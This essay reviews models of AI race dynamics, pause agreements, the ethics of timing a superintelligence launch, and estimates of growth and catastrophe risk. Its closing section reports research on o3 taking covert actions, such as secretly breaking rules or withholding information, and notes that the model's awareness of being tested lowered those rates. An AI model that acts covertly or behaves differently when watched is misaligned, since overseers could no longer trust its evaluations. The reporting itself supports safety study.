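Companies and governments may race even when they would all be better off going slowly. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an example with two countries that each choose to pause or advance. Survival is worth 1 to each country and sole control of advanced AI another 4, which they share equally if they make the same choice. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country's payoffs are:

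| Its own choice | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer 2.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause can't solve it, because each country would gain by breaking the promise.

The prisoner's dilemma disappears if one country racing alone is dangerous enough. If the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent even when only one country advances, advancing alone is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, less than the 2.5 each country gets when both pause. Each country then wants to pause if it trusts the other to pause, and to race if it doesn't. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that states face a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing is riskier and less rewarding than its supporters think and makes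 opponents more likely to race.

Some developers describe their position as a problem of trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements are weak evidence, because a company that would secretly break an agreement has every reason to say the same.

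### More rivals, closer rivals

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of this race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill for winning.

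A calculation with two teams shows why. Let s be the chance that the winner's AI is safe, and suppose that cutting s from 1 to 0 gains a team one unit of speed. The leader is ahead by Δ units. A team values its own safe success at 1, its rival's at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, so e measures enmity. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It prefers this to losing when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, so the safest the leader can be without inviting the follower to overtake is

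s = Δ / e,

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, meaning that the follower finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the AI is safe only 20 percent of the time. If e is 0.4, it is safe half the time. If the teams are level, they cut safety to nothing.

The best team's lead usually shrinks as more teams compete. If skills are random, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and e = 1, the average lead over the runner-up is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent. Halving the range of skills halves both the average lead and the chance of a safe outcome.

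Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger increases as teams learn more about one another, but this doesn't hold in every case. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies two opposite effects: rivals may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but may cut corners to win if they discover that they are close. In the two-team calculation, a leader known to be far ahead can be fully safe, while one known to be level with its rival must give up safety entirely.

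Companies might race to build AGI even if they expect winning to leave them worse off than if nobody built it. Suppose the winner gains 10 with 80 percent probability, and a catastrophe worth −60 to everyone happens the other 20 percent of the time. Winning then has an expected value of 8 − 12 = −4. If a rival wins, the company faces the same risk without the prize, for an expected value of −12, so a company that expects somebody to build AGI would rather do it itself. Everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI, which has a value of 0.

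In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that competing developers go faster than a planner would in markets above a critical size. In their model, each firm makes a one-time choice of how to divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which raises the probability of doom once AGI arrives. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers that probability depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public developer can therefore help only in some circumstances.

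*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses Gan's takeoff model to try to separate the effect of the prize for commercial leadership from that of the shared danger. In the model, three racing laboratories finish in 18 months, while a common rule on research shares would stretch development to 69 months. Removing the contest for commercial leadership closes over nine-tenths of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 69 percent of the gap if that probability is 25 percent. These figures depend on removing the contest before addressing the shared danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 and 44 percent of the gap, respectively.

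A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. In the model, laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace even without a rule if they all published their capability findings at once, since none could get ahead. But publishing them would also give those findings to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

### When self-interest is enough

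A disaster would also end the developers' own profits, which gives them some reason to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' full speed. There is no danger while safety research can handle both firms' AI. Once either firm's AI exceeds that limit, both firms face a hazard rate λ, which is constant in the simplest version. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by a proportion α and lowers its rival's by β.

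To pace, in this model, is to advance only as fast as safety research does. The main theorem divides the possible hazards into three ranges:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain permanent pacing and racing is stable.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing isn't.

If α = 10 percent, β = 5 percent and g = 0.5, the limits on the hazard are 2.5 and 5 percent a year. When two evenly matched firms race instead of pacing, both firms' profits grow 2.5 percentage points faster, so at a hazard below 2.5 percent they would race even if they trusted each other completely. Between the limits, both firms prefer that they both pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless. Above 5 percent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

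Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster. If g is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the limits fall to 1 and 2 percent. Patient firms are also more willing to pace if the hazard grows as they get further ahead of safety research.

The firms in this model care only about lost profits, so even perfect cooperation between them may be far too risky for everyone else. Jones's planner wouldn't switch on an AI that brings 10 percent growth if its hazard rate were above about 1.7 percent a year. In the example, firms would still race at that rate, and they would also race if the true hazard were 10 percent but they believed it was 2 percent.

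In the middle range, each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But the firms have to notice a breach, and a company can improve its internal models for months before it releases one. With a discount rate of 8 percent and a hazard of 3 percent, the formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that pacing survives if a rival's progress stays hidden for up to 3.9 years. At a hazard of 2.6 percent, the limit is only about nine months. If all the yearly rates in the example were ten times as high, as they might be in a fast takeoff, these limits would be a tenth as long. Outside evaluators with access to internal models could detect a breach sooner and make pacing easier.

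Faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, both firms race until a disaster occurs. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make cooperation harder, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough.

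The size of the lead also affects cooperation. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader paces by giving up its lead and letting its rival catch up. At a hazard of 3 percent in the example, it will do this if the lead is less than about two years of full-speed work, and otherwise keeps racing. A small lead therefore helps cooperation in this model, whereas in the two-team race above, a team with a small lead could not take precautions without risking defeat. The results differ because the first team to finish that race wins everything, while here both firms keep earning profits.

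### When slowing down alone backfires

If a careful leader slows down and a careless rival wins, the slowdown may raise the total risk. Suppose that the leader would certainly win at full speed, with a probability p of catastrophe. Slowing down lowers this to q if it still wins, but gives the rival a probability w of winning instead, with a risk of R. If the first successful AI ends the danger from its competitors, slowing down raises total risk when

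w > (p − q) / (R − q).

For example, suppose p is 20 percent, q is 10 percent and R is 50 percent. The slowdown backfires if it gives the rival more than a 25 percent chance of winning. If R were 30 percent, the threshold would be 50 percent. If the rival were no more dangerous than the leader at full speed, the slowdown could never backfire in this way.

The chance that the rival wins depends on how far behind it is and how quickly it can catch up. Gan assumes that the rival is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted. Catching up takes that long because 81 percent of the rival's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and the rival has less to copy as it gets closer. Better security against leaks therefore gives the leader more time. Halving the spread of ideas would lengthen the leader's longest safe pause from 12 months to about 15,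 while halving the growth of the rival's research capacity would lengthen it to only 13.4.

Staying ahead isn't enough, however, because a follower can cause a catastrophe without winning. In Gan's simulation the follower keeps racing and learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The leader stays ahead under every policy shown here, but the probability of catastrophe varies enormously:

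| Leader's policy | From leader's AI | From follower's AI | Total | Total if the follower's danger outlasts the leader's arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models allowed in AI research | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |

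The risk ceiling backfires because it slows the leader late in development, when systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to reach the same level. It lowers the risk from the leader's systems by 18 percentage points but raises the risk from the follower's by 34. The 12-month pause comes at the start, when systems are weaker.

The low totals hold only if whoever finishes first can somehow end the danger from the other side's AI. The last column shows that if the follower instead continues to the same level, even the best of these policies leaves an 86 percent risk. Helping the follower would then reduce the risk more than these policies do. If it learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the risk after the leader's 12-month pause would fall from 94 to 62 percent, and lower still if it also adopted half of what the leader learned. The dispute over how large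 a lead the United States has over China therefore matters less if the two can share safety research.

### Agreements that weaken as computers improve

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, so they can pause for longer than the leader could alone. In Gan's simulation, a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk from 80 to 7 percent, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. Without that assumption, the risk after the same pause is 79 percent.

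Each country still has to be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. With the payoffs in the two-country example, a country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If the other side finds out in time and restarts its own programme, both go back to the race, which is worth 1.0. The restart is a credible threat because the other side would get only 0.6 by waiting. Cheating is no better than complying when the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent, since

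0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

How much monitoring this takes depends on the response window, the time between the start of a secret programme and the moment it catches up. Inspectors must detect a hidden programme at a rate of 3.2 percent a month if the window is 12 months, and at twice that rate if it is 6 months. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. At the cost Gan assumes, the countries can afford a detection rate of up to 5.6 percent a month, which is enough only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

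The window shrinks during the pause even though neither country's AI improves. Computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. Catching up would take 12 months if the programme started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring cost after 18.9 months, far short of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project proposes.

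Several things change that date:

- If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold for 31.8 months, close to the end of the planned three-year pause. If it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.
- If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months.
- If the countries also agree to match their safety research, and inspectors can verify it, cooperation is worth more and lasts 25.5 months.
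- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and an agreement is possible only with cheaper monitoring.

The window shrinks only as computing power grows, so an agreement that also froze each side's stock of chips would stop it from shrinking. But inspectors would then have to verify the freeze too.

The exact dates are unreliable because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and the payoffs assume a much safer race than his simulation does. At the simulation's 80 percent risk, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race easier to survive, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. If racing at full speed carries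 a 25 percent risk, cooperation is so little better than racing that the agreement lasts only a few days at the assumed monitoring cost.

Deterrence also works only if a government weighs its options as the model assumes. With a 32 percent chance of timely detection, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times as much as either country would be willing to pay for.

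## Whose welfare the calculation counts

Even a planner with no rivals, free to choose any launch date, would have to decide whose welfare to count. The person-affecting view counts only the welfare of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts the welfare of people whose existence depends on our choice. On that view, extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it also prevents the lives of everyone who would have come later.

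### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

Bostrom (2003) opens *Astronomical Waste* with an apparent argument for haste. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars, and Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each, or 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for a century, every century of delay in settling these stars loses 10²³ possible lives, or about 30 trillion a second.

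If computers could run human minds, the loss would be far larger. Bostrom estimates that each star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that running a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at a time, and each second of delay would lose more than 10²⁸ lives.

Someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible might conclude that nothing matters more than speed. Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay people could realistically cause lasts years or decades. Suppose that the future would last a billion years and that every year of it is equally valuable. A delay of d years loses d billionths of the total, while lowering existential risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. The two are equal when

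d = 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years.

By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in a billion. The number of people per star doesn't affect this threshold, because it increases the losses from delay and extinction in the same proportion.

The argument holds only if future lives are worth living and the planner doesn't discount them at a steady rate. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, an endless future is worth only 100 good years today, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies about one year of delay instead of 10 million.

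Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view in 2003. If nobody alive will live to see the settlement of space, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each person's life. He called that a large disaster, but one comparable to poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live long enough to share in that future, they have an enormous amount to gain, but only if it arrives before they die. Someone who holds this view therefore has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against that of dying in a catastrophe. Häggström finds the focus on people alive today in Bostrom's 2026 paper very uncharacteristic of him, but the paper develops an argument Bostrom sketched in 2003.

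### One set of facts, two launch dates

Suppose that launching a superintelligence today carries a 50 percent risk of extinction and that safety work cuts this risk by a tenth each year. As in Bostrom's timing model, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. Other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year until the launch. The table follows from these assumptions:

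| Wait | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives | Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch | Life expectancy of people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 81% | 64% | 910 years |
| 16 years | 9% | 89% | 61% | 865 years |
| 20 years | 6% | 92% | 57% | 815 years |
| 38 years | 0.9% | 95% | 38% | 560 years |

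A planner who counts only people alive today waits 9.4 years, the delay that maximizes those people's life expectancy. One who wants humanity to survive waits 38 years, although about 60 percent of the people alive today would die in the meantime.

If the risk fell by only 1 percent a year, the person-affecting planner would launch today, at a 50 percent risk of killing everyone. The impersonal planner would wait about 170 years, until the risk had fallen to 9 percent, and everyone alive today would be dead by then.

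### Do people care only about the living?

Bostrom begins his case for examining the interests of the living by noting that 170,000 people die every day, many of whom a successful superintelligence might have saved. In his replies to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that governments behave more like person-affecting planners than impersonal ones. They spend much more on their current citizens than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change, and they leave large debts to later generations.

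Matthew Barnett goes further in a comment on the same paper. He thinks society should usually do what benefits the billions of people who are alive or soon will be, and he objects to letting speculation about the next few million years make their weight negligible. In Bostrom's own numbers, for example, eight billion people amount to less than one part in ten trillion of the 10²³ possible lives.

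The obvious reply is that people can care less about future generations than about the living without being indifferent to them. If everyone became infertile tomorrow but otherwise lived out a happy life, most people would surely call it a catastrophe, and not only because some of them had wanted children. A planner who counts only the welfare of the living would object only to the extent that the infertility made living people's lives worse.

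One forum commenter doubts that people care much about humanity's distant future, because birth rates are falling, people save as if they discount the future heavily, and carbon emissions keep rising. This behavior is decent evidence that people put themselves and their families first, but it does little to show that they wouldn't mind if humanity ended. Someone who chooses to have one child instead of three may still care a great deal about whether that child can have children.

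Bostrom expects people's love for their children, which favours waiting, to roughly cancel out their love for their parents, which favours haste. But he compares only living relatives. Many people also hope for grandchildren who haven't been born yet, and counting them would strengthen the case for waiting but not the case for haste.

A different commenter objects that people may not want what the model offers, since societies give almost no priority to extreme longevity and often view it negatively. That may be because nobody has ever been able to provide it. People spend a growing share of their income on health, which suggests they would accept extra healthy years if a doctor offered them. But it doesn't show that they would risk everyone's life to get them, and neither view of whose welfare counts settles whether a planner may take that risk without their consent.

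### Priority for those with the least time

Averages also hide conflicts of interest among people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch. The old and the sick are less likely to survive a wait, and people whose lives are hard have less to lose and more to gain.

In the example with a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, his formula implies that someone with 10 years left to live would launch after about four months, when the risk was 48 percent. Someone with 60 years left would wait nearly 13 years, until the risk had fallen to 13 percent. If half the population had 10 years left and half had 60, a planner who valued everyone's years equally would wait 4.2 years.

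Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, a position called prioritarianism. If the planner counted each year for the older half twice, the wait would shrink from 4.2 years to 2.4. Bostrom finds that poverty strengthens the argument for a shorter wait, because people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

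But the prioritarian case for haste assumes that the benefits reach the people who need them most. One reader asked why everyone should expect a longer life, given the many obstacles. If only the rich could afford rejuvenation, the poor would face the same risk of extinction but benefit much less.

The argument also depends on who counts as worse off. A 20-year-old who will die at 30 has had a shorter life than a healthy 80-year-old, but has about as many years left. Bostrom rejects the idea that people have a weaker claim simply because they have already lived longer. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that lets them live to 50. If there is only one dose, he thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it. If total lifespan is what matters, people around 80 in rich countries are among the worst off, because younger people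 can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress, and this again favours an early launch.

On the view that Bostrom calls the "full cup", it is bad to die before about 70, but years beyond that add little. The old then have almost nothing to gain from longer lives, while the young could lose the decades that matter most, so the best wait before launch becomes significantly longer. Take a 30-year-old who would otherwise live to 70 and values no year after that. If superintelligence made life twice as good, this person would prefer launching now to never launching only if the risk were below 50 percent, compared with 98.6 percent in Bostrom's basic model. If it made life no better, no risk would be acceptable.

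Bostrom thinks people find the full cup attractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence against the claim that life after 70 is worth little. But it doesn't show whether life after 800 years would be worth as much to people as life in their eighties, and Bostrom's high cutoffs for acceptable risk depend on centuries of extra life being worth a lot.

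### Is extinction worse than the deaths it causes?

Jones's planner treats a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population, but many people think the risk of extinction is worse. If a tenth die, the survivors can rebuild, have children and carry on what the dead had started. Someone could argue the reverse, since extinction leaves nobody behind to grieve, but this argument seems weak.

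Extra aversion to extinction is easy to add to the models. Suppose that the planner counts extinction as m times as bad as the ordinary formula implies. Going ahead at a risk of δ is then worthwhile if

(1 − δ) × gain > δ × m × loss,

where the gain is how much a successful AI would add to welfare and the loss is all the welfare people would have had without it. The odds of extinction that the planner will accept, δ/(1 − δ), are therefore m times lower than before. Applied to three of the earlier cutoffs, with γ = 2 in Jones's model, this gives:

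| Weight on extinction (m) | Jones, 10% growth | Jones, 10% growth and half the mortality | Bostrom, launch now or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 29% | 97% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 17% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 77% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 25% |

At m = 2, a one-in-ten chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of a fifth of the population. At m = 10, it is as bad as the certain death of nearly everyone, with just enough survivors to continue the species. People who care about humanity's survival could reasonably set m that high, and Jones's planner would then accept very little risk even in exchange for large medical gains.

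Bostrom's cutoff hardly changes at m = 2 because he assumes people would gain 34 times as many years as they stand to lose. But his planner, unlike Jones's, gives no weight to future generations, so there is more reason to choose a high m in Bostrom's model.

### Does faster progress have lasting value?

Most of these calculations treat earlier progress as a benefit, but the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that the long-run value of bringing all progress forward depends on whether this also brings forward the end of humanity.

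Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of life is worth 1 today and that this value rises steadily to 10 when humanity ends a thousand years from now. If progress jumps ahead by a year, people skip a year worth 1. If an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, they also get an extra year worth 10 at the end, for a net gain of 9. But if humanity will end because it reaches some dangerous technology, the end also comes a year sooner, so people lose a year worth 1 and gain nothing.

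In *Astronomical Waste*, the stars burn out at the same time however fast humanity progresses, so the end date is fixed and each year of delay is a loss. If misaligned superintelligence is the main threat, the end date depends largely on technology, and developing that technology sooner has no lasting benefit unless doing so also makes its arrival safer. But Ord's argument is about humanity's whole history, and a patient whom an earlier cure would save still benefits from it, whatever happens in a thousand years.

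O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, challenge growth as a measure of benefit. They draw on post-growth economics, whose supporters reject rising GDP as a goal for wealthy nations. Once people's needs are met, they argue, more income does little for wellbeing, while production continues to use energy and materials. Greater efficiency may not help, because people tend to respond by producing and consuming more. Explosive growth from AI could therefore be catastrophic for the environment.

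If O'Neill and colleagues are right, Jones's cutoffs without medical gains are too high for rich countries. At γ = 2, extra consumption already adds little to the average American's utility, and they would put the benefit lower still, even before subtracting environmental damage. Their argument is weaker for the billions of people who still can't meet their essential needs. It also mostly doesn't affect the medical case for AI, since they accept that AI could greatly improve health. And it is disputed that extra income does little for people in rich countries. Trammell and Jones's estimates of lifetime utility suggest large gains since 1940, though the estimates depend heavily on the interest rate.

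O'Neill and colleagues also claim that developing general AI in a growth-oriented economy would train it to pursue exponential growth as a goal. They give little support for this. Companies train AI to perform tasks that customers will pay for, and a company's pursuit of growth doesn't automatically become a goal of its software. Their argument that competition and profit conflict with safety is much stronger, and people can accept it without rejecting growth. They propose treating AI as a commons, capping the resources it uses, and favouring AI tools over systems that act on their own.

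### Choosing a date without settling the ethics

Someone unsure which view is right might weight the value each view assigns to an outcome by the probability that the view is correct. The impersonal view then determines the result almost automatically, because even at a probability of 1 percent, 10²³ possible lives count as 10²¹, far more than the eight billion people alive today. The decision therefore depends on whichever view involves the largest numbers, however doubtful that view is.

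In a reply to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that the person-affecting view could instead be one caucus in a "moral parliament", where imaginary delegates represent each view in proportion to its plausibility. The delegates bargain, so no view wins just because its estimates of value are larger.

In the example with a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delegates have plenty of room to bargain. Waiting 16 years instead of 9.4 halves the launch risk and reduces the life expectancy of people alive today by only 5 percent. Waiting 20 years reduces it by about 11 percent and raises humanity's chance of survival from 81 to 92 percent. The impersonal delegates want to wait another 18 years, which would raise the chance of survival by only three more points and reduce the life expectancy of people alive today far more than the first 20 years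 would. Waiting 16 to 20 years looks like a sensible compromise.

Compromise is much harder when safety work is slow. If the risk fell by 1 percent a year, people alive today would lose 26 percent of their life expectancy with a 20-year wait, and the risk at launch would fall only from 50 to 41 percent. If the risk halved every year, the person-affecting planner would wait 3.9 years and the impersonal planner 8.4. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to speed up safety research, even if they disagree about whose welfare counts.

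## What is known about the growth and risk figures

No matter whose welfare the planner counts, the models cannot produce a recommendation without estimates of how much AI would raise growth, how likely a catastrophe is, and how quickly safety work lowers that likelihood.

### How much faster the economy could grow

The highest growth forecasts assume that machines take over all work. In that case, Growiec and Prettner think output could grow about as fast as computing power, which they estimate grows 20 to 30 percent a year. They assume that energy, cooling and the electricity grid never limit this growth, but accept that these constraints could slow it.

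In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent over ten years, or less than 0.1 percent a year. He expected AI to profitably take over 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks in that time, and multiplied that share by an average cost saving of about 14 percent. Growiec and Prettner reply that this method of counting tasks fails once AI also does research, because better AI then helps build better AI.

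Much of the disagreement is about how quickly machines take over tasks and how badly the remaining ones hold everything else back. In one of Jones's models, automation adds

θ / (1 − σ)

to long-run growth. Here θ is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 (an illustrative value), automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives 2 percent growth, about what the United States has had for 150 years. Growth of 10 percent would require automating 5 percent of them each year, and 30 percent growth would require 15 percent. The limit disappears if machines can do all the research. Growth could then keep accelerating, for example if existing ideas make new ones easier to find.

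Computers are a good example of how remaining tasks hold growth back. They are everywhere, but their prices fell so fast that they have earned only about 2 to 3 percent of national income since the 1980s, according to Jones's data, and most income still goes to scarce inputs.

Nobody knows when full automation might arrive, and forecasts depend on how the question is worded. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, describes a December 2024 survey of AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

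Most measured gains so far are in writing software and in AI research. In October 2025 Jones put the productivity gain in software at 25 percent, and he saw no acceleration in national income. The Mother Jones article *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports on a November 2026 study by METR, a research nonprofit that spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR concluded that AI development there, judged by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusion.

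If METR is right, the feedback that Acemoglu left out has begun in at least one company. But faster progress on tests is very different from 10 percent GDP growth. Jones calls his 10 percent figure a thought experiment, and no measurement since then justifies treating it as a forecast.

### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe are almost entirely opinion. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and about 10 percent replied. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio, the median answer was 10 percent, up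 from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent.

Estimates vary widely around the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the 25th percentile as 1 percent and the 75th as 25 percent, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Respondents were already divided in the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, where between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

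The low response rate could bias the result in either direction. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts drew on. The question also covers disempowerment, whereas Jones's models count only deaths.

Forecasters who answered a different question gave lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert forecasts were:

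| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The forecasts therefore compare weak AI with strong AI, so the fivefold difference by 2100 shouldn't be read as the effect of speed. The forecasts don't show whether a slower route to the same strong AI would be safer, although the forecasters argued that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt.

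Estimates of the probability of catastrophe become very high when catastrophe is defined broadly enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They thought 18 of these each had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

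Some people who work on AI safety give much higher figures for extinction. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts it at about 50 percent, mostly because of actions taken in the next few to ten years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

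Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 percent chance that humans lose control in an 18-month takeoff. This estimate is one group's judgment and is not based on a survey.

### Converting one kind of probability into another

None of these figures can go straight into the models. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a probability of extinction says little without its time span. If the danger is spread evenly over a period, the hazard rate is

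−ln(1 − p) / years,

where p is the probability for the whole period. A 10 percent risk is 0.11 percent a year if it covers a century, 1.05 percent a year if it covers a decade and 7 percent a year if it all falls in an 18-month takeoff. The main AI Impacts question gives no time limit, so its median of 10 percent is compatible with all three. AI Impacts' *FAQ* distinguishes risk for all time from risk within the next 100 years, but even a century-long limit doesn't say when the danger comes.

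The hazard probably changes over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for rapid progress imply a hazard of about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and 0.1 percent a year for the rest of the century.

Converting a total risk into a risk per launch is a different calculation, which depends on the chance and number of launches. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 10 percent and the chance that anyone ever builds a superintelligence at 50 percent. If all the danger comes from that one step, the risk per launch is 0.10/0.50, or 20 percent. If the chance of building it is one in three, the risk per launch is 30 percent, just above the 29 percent that Jones's planner accepts when γ is 2 and AI brings 10 percent growth and halves mortality. If people are instead certain to launch five equally dangerous systems, a total risk of 10 percent means a risk of 2.1 percent per launch.

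Converting a launch risk into a yearly hazard can also make delay look safer than it is. A single launch with a 10 percent risk averages 1.05 percent a year if it is ten years away and 0.21 percent if it is fifty years away, but the launch is equally risky in both cases.

Using forecasts to set policy can also be circular. One reader of Hanania's article notes that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or curb AI. If a planner decided against curbs because these optimists' risk estimates were low, the planner would remove the reason the estimates were low.

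### Why nobody has measured safety progress in units of risk

To measure the rate of safety progress, researchers would have to know the risk of a launch before and after their work. Nobody has ever launched a superintelligence, so there are no successes or failures to count. Even if people could repeat the launch, they would need about 300 launches without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the risk per launch was below 1 percent.

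Researchers can count how often today's models misbehave in tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, a factor of about 30. If extinction risk had fallen by the same factor, this one project would have achieved as much as cutting that risk by 10 percent a year for 33 years.

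The trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear outside the tests.

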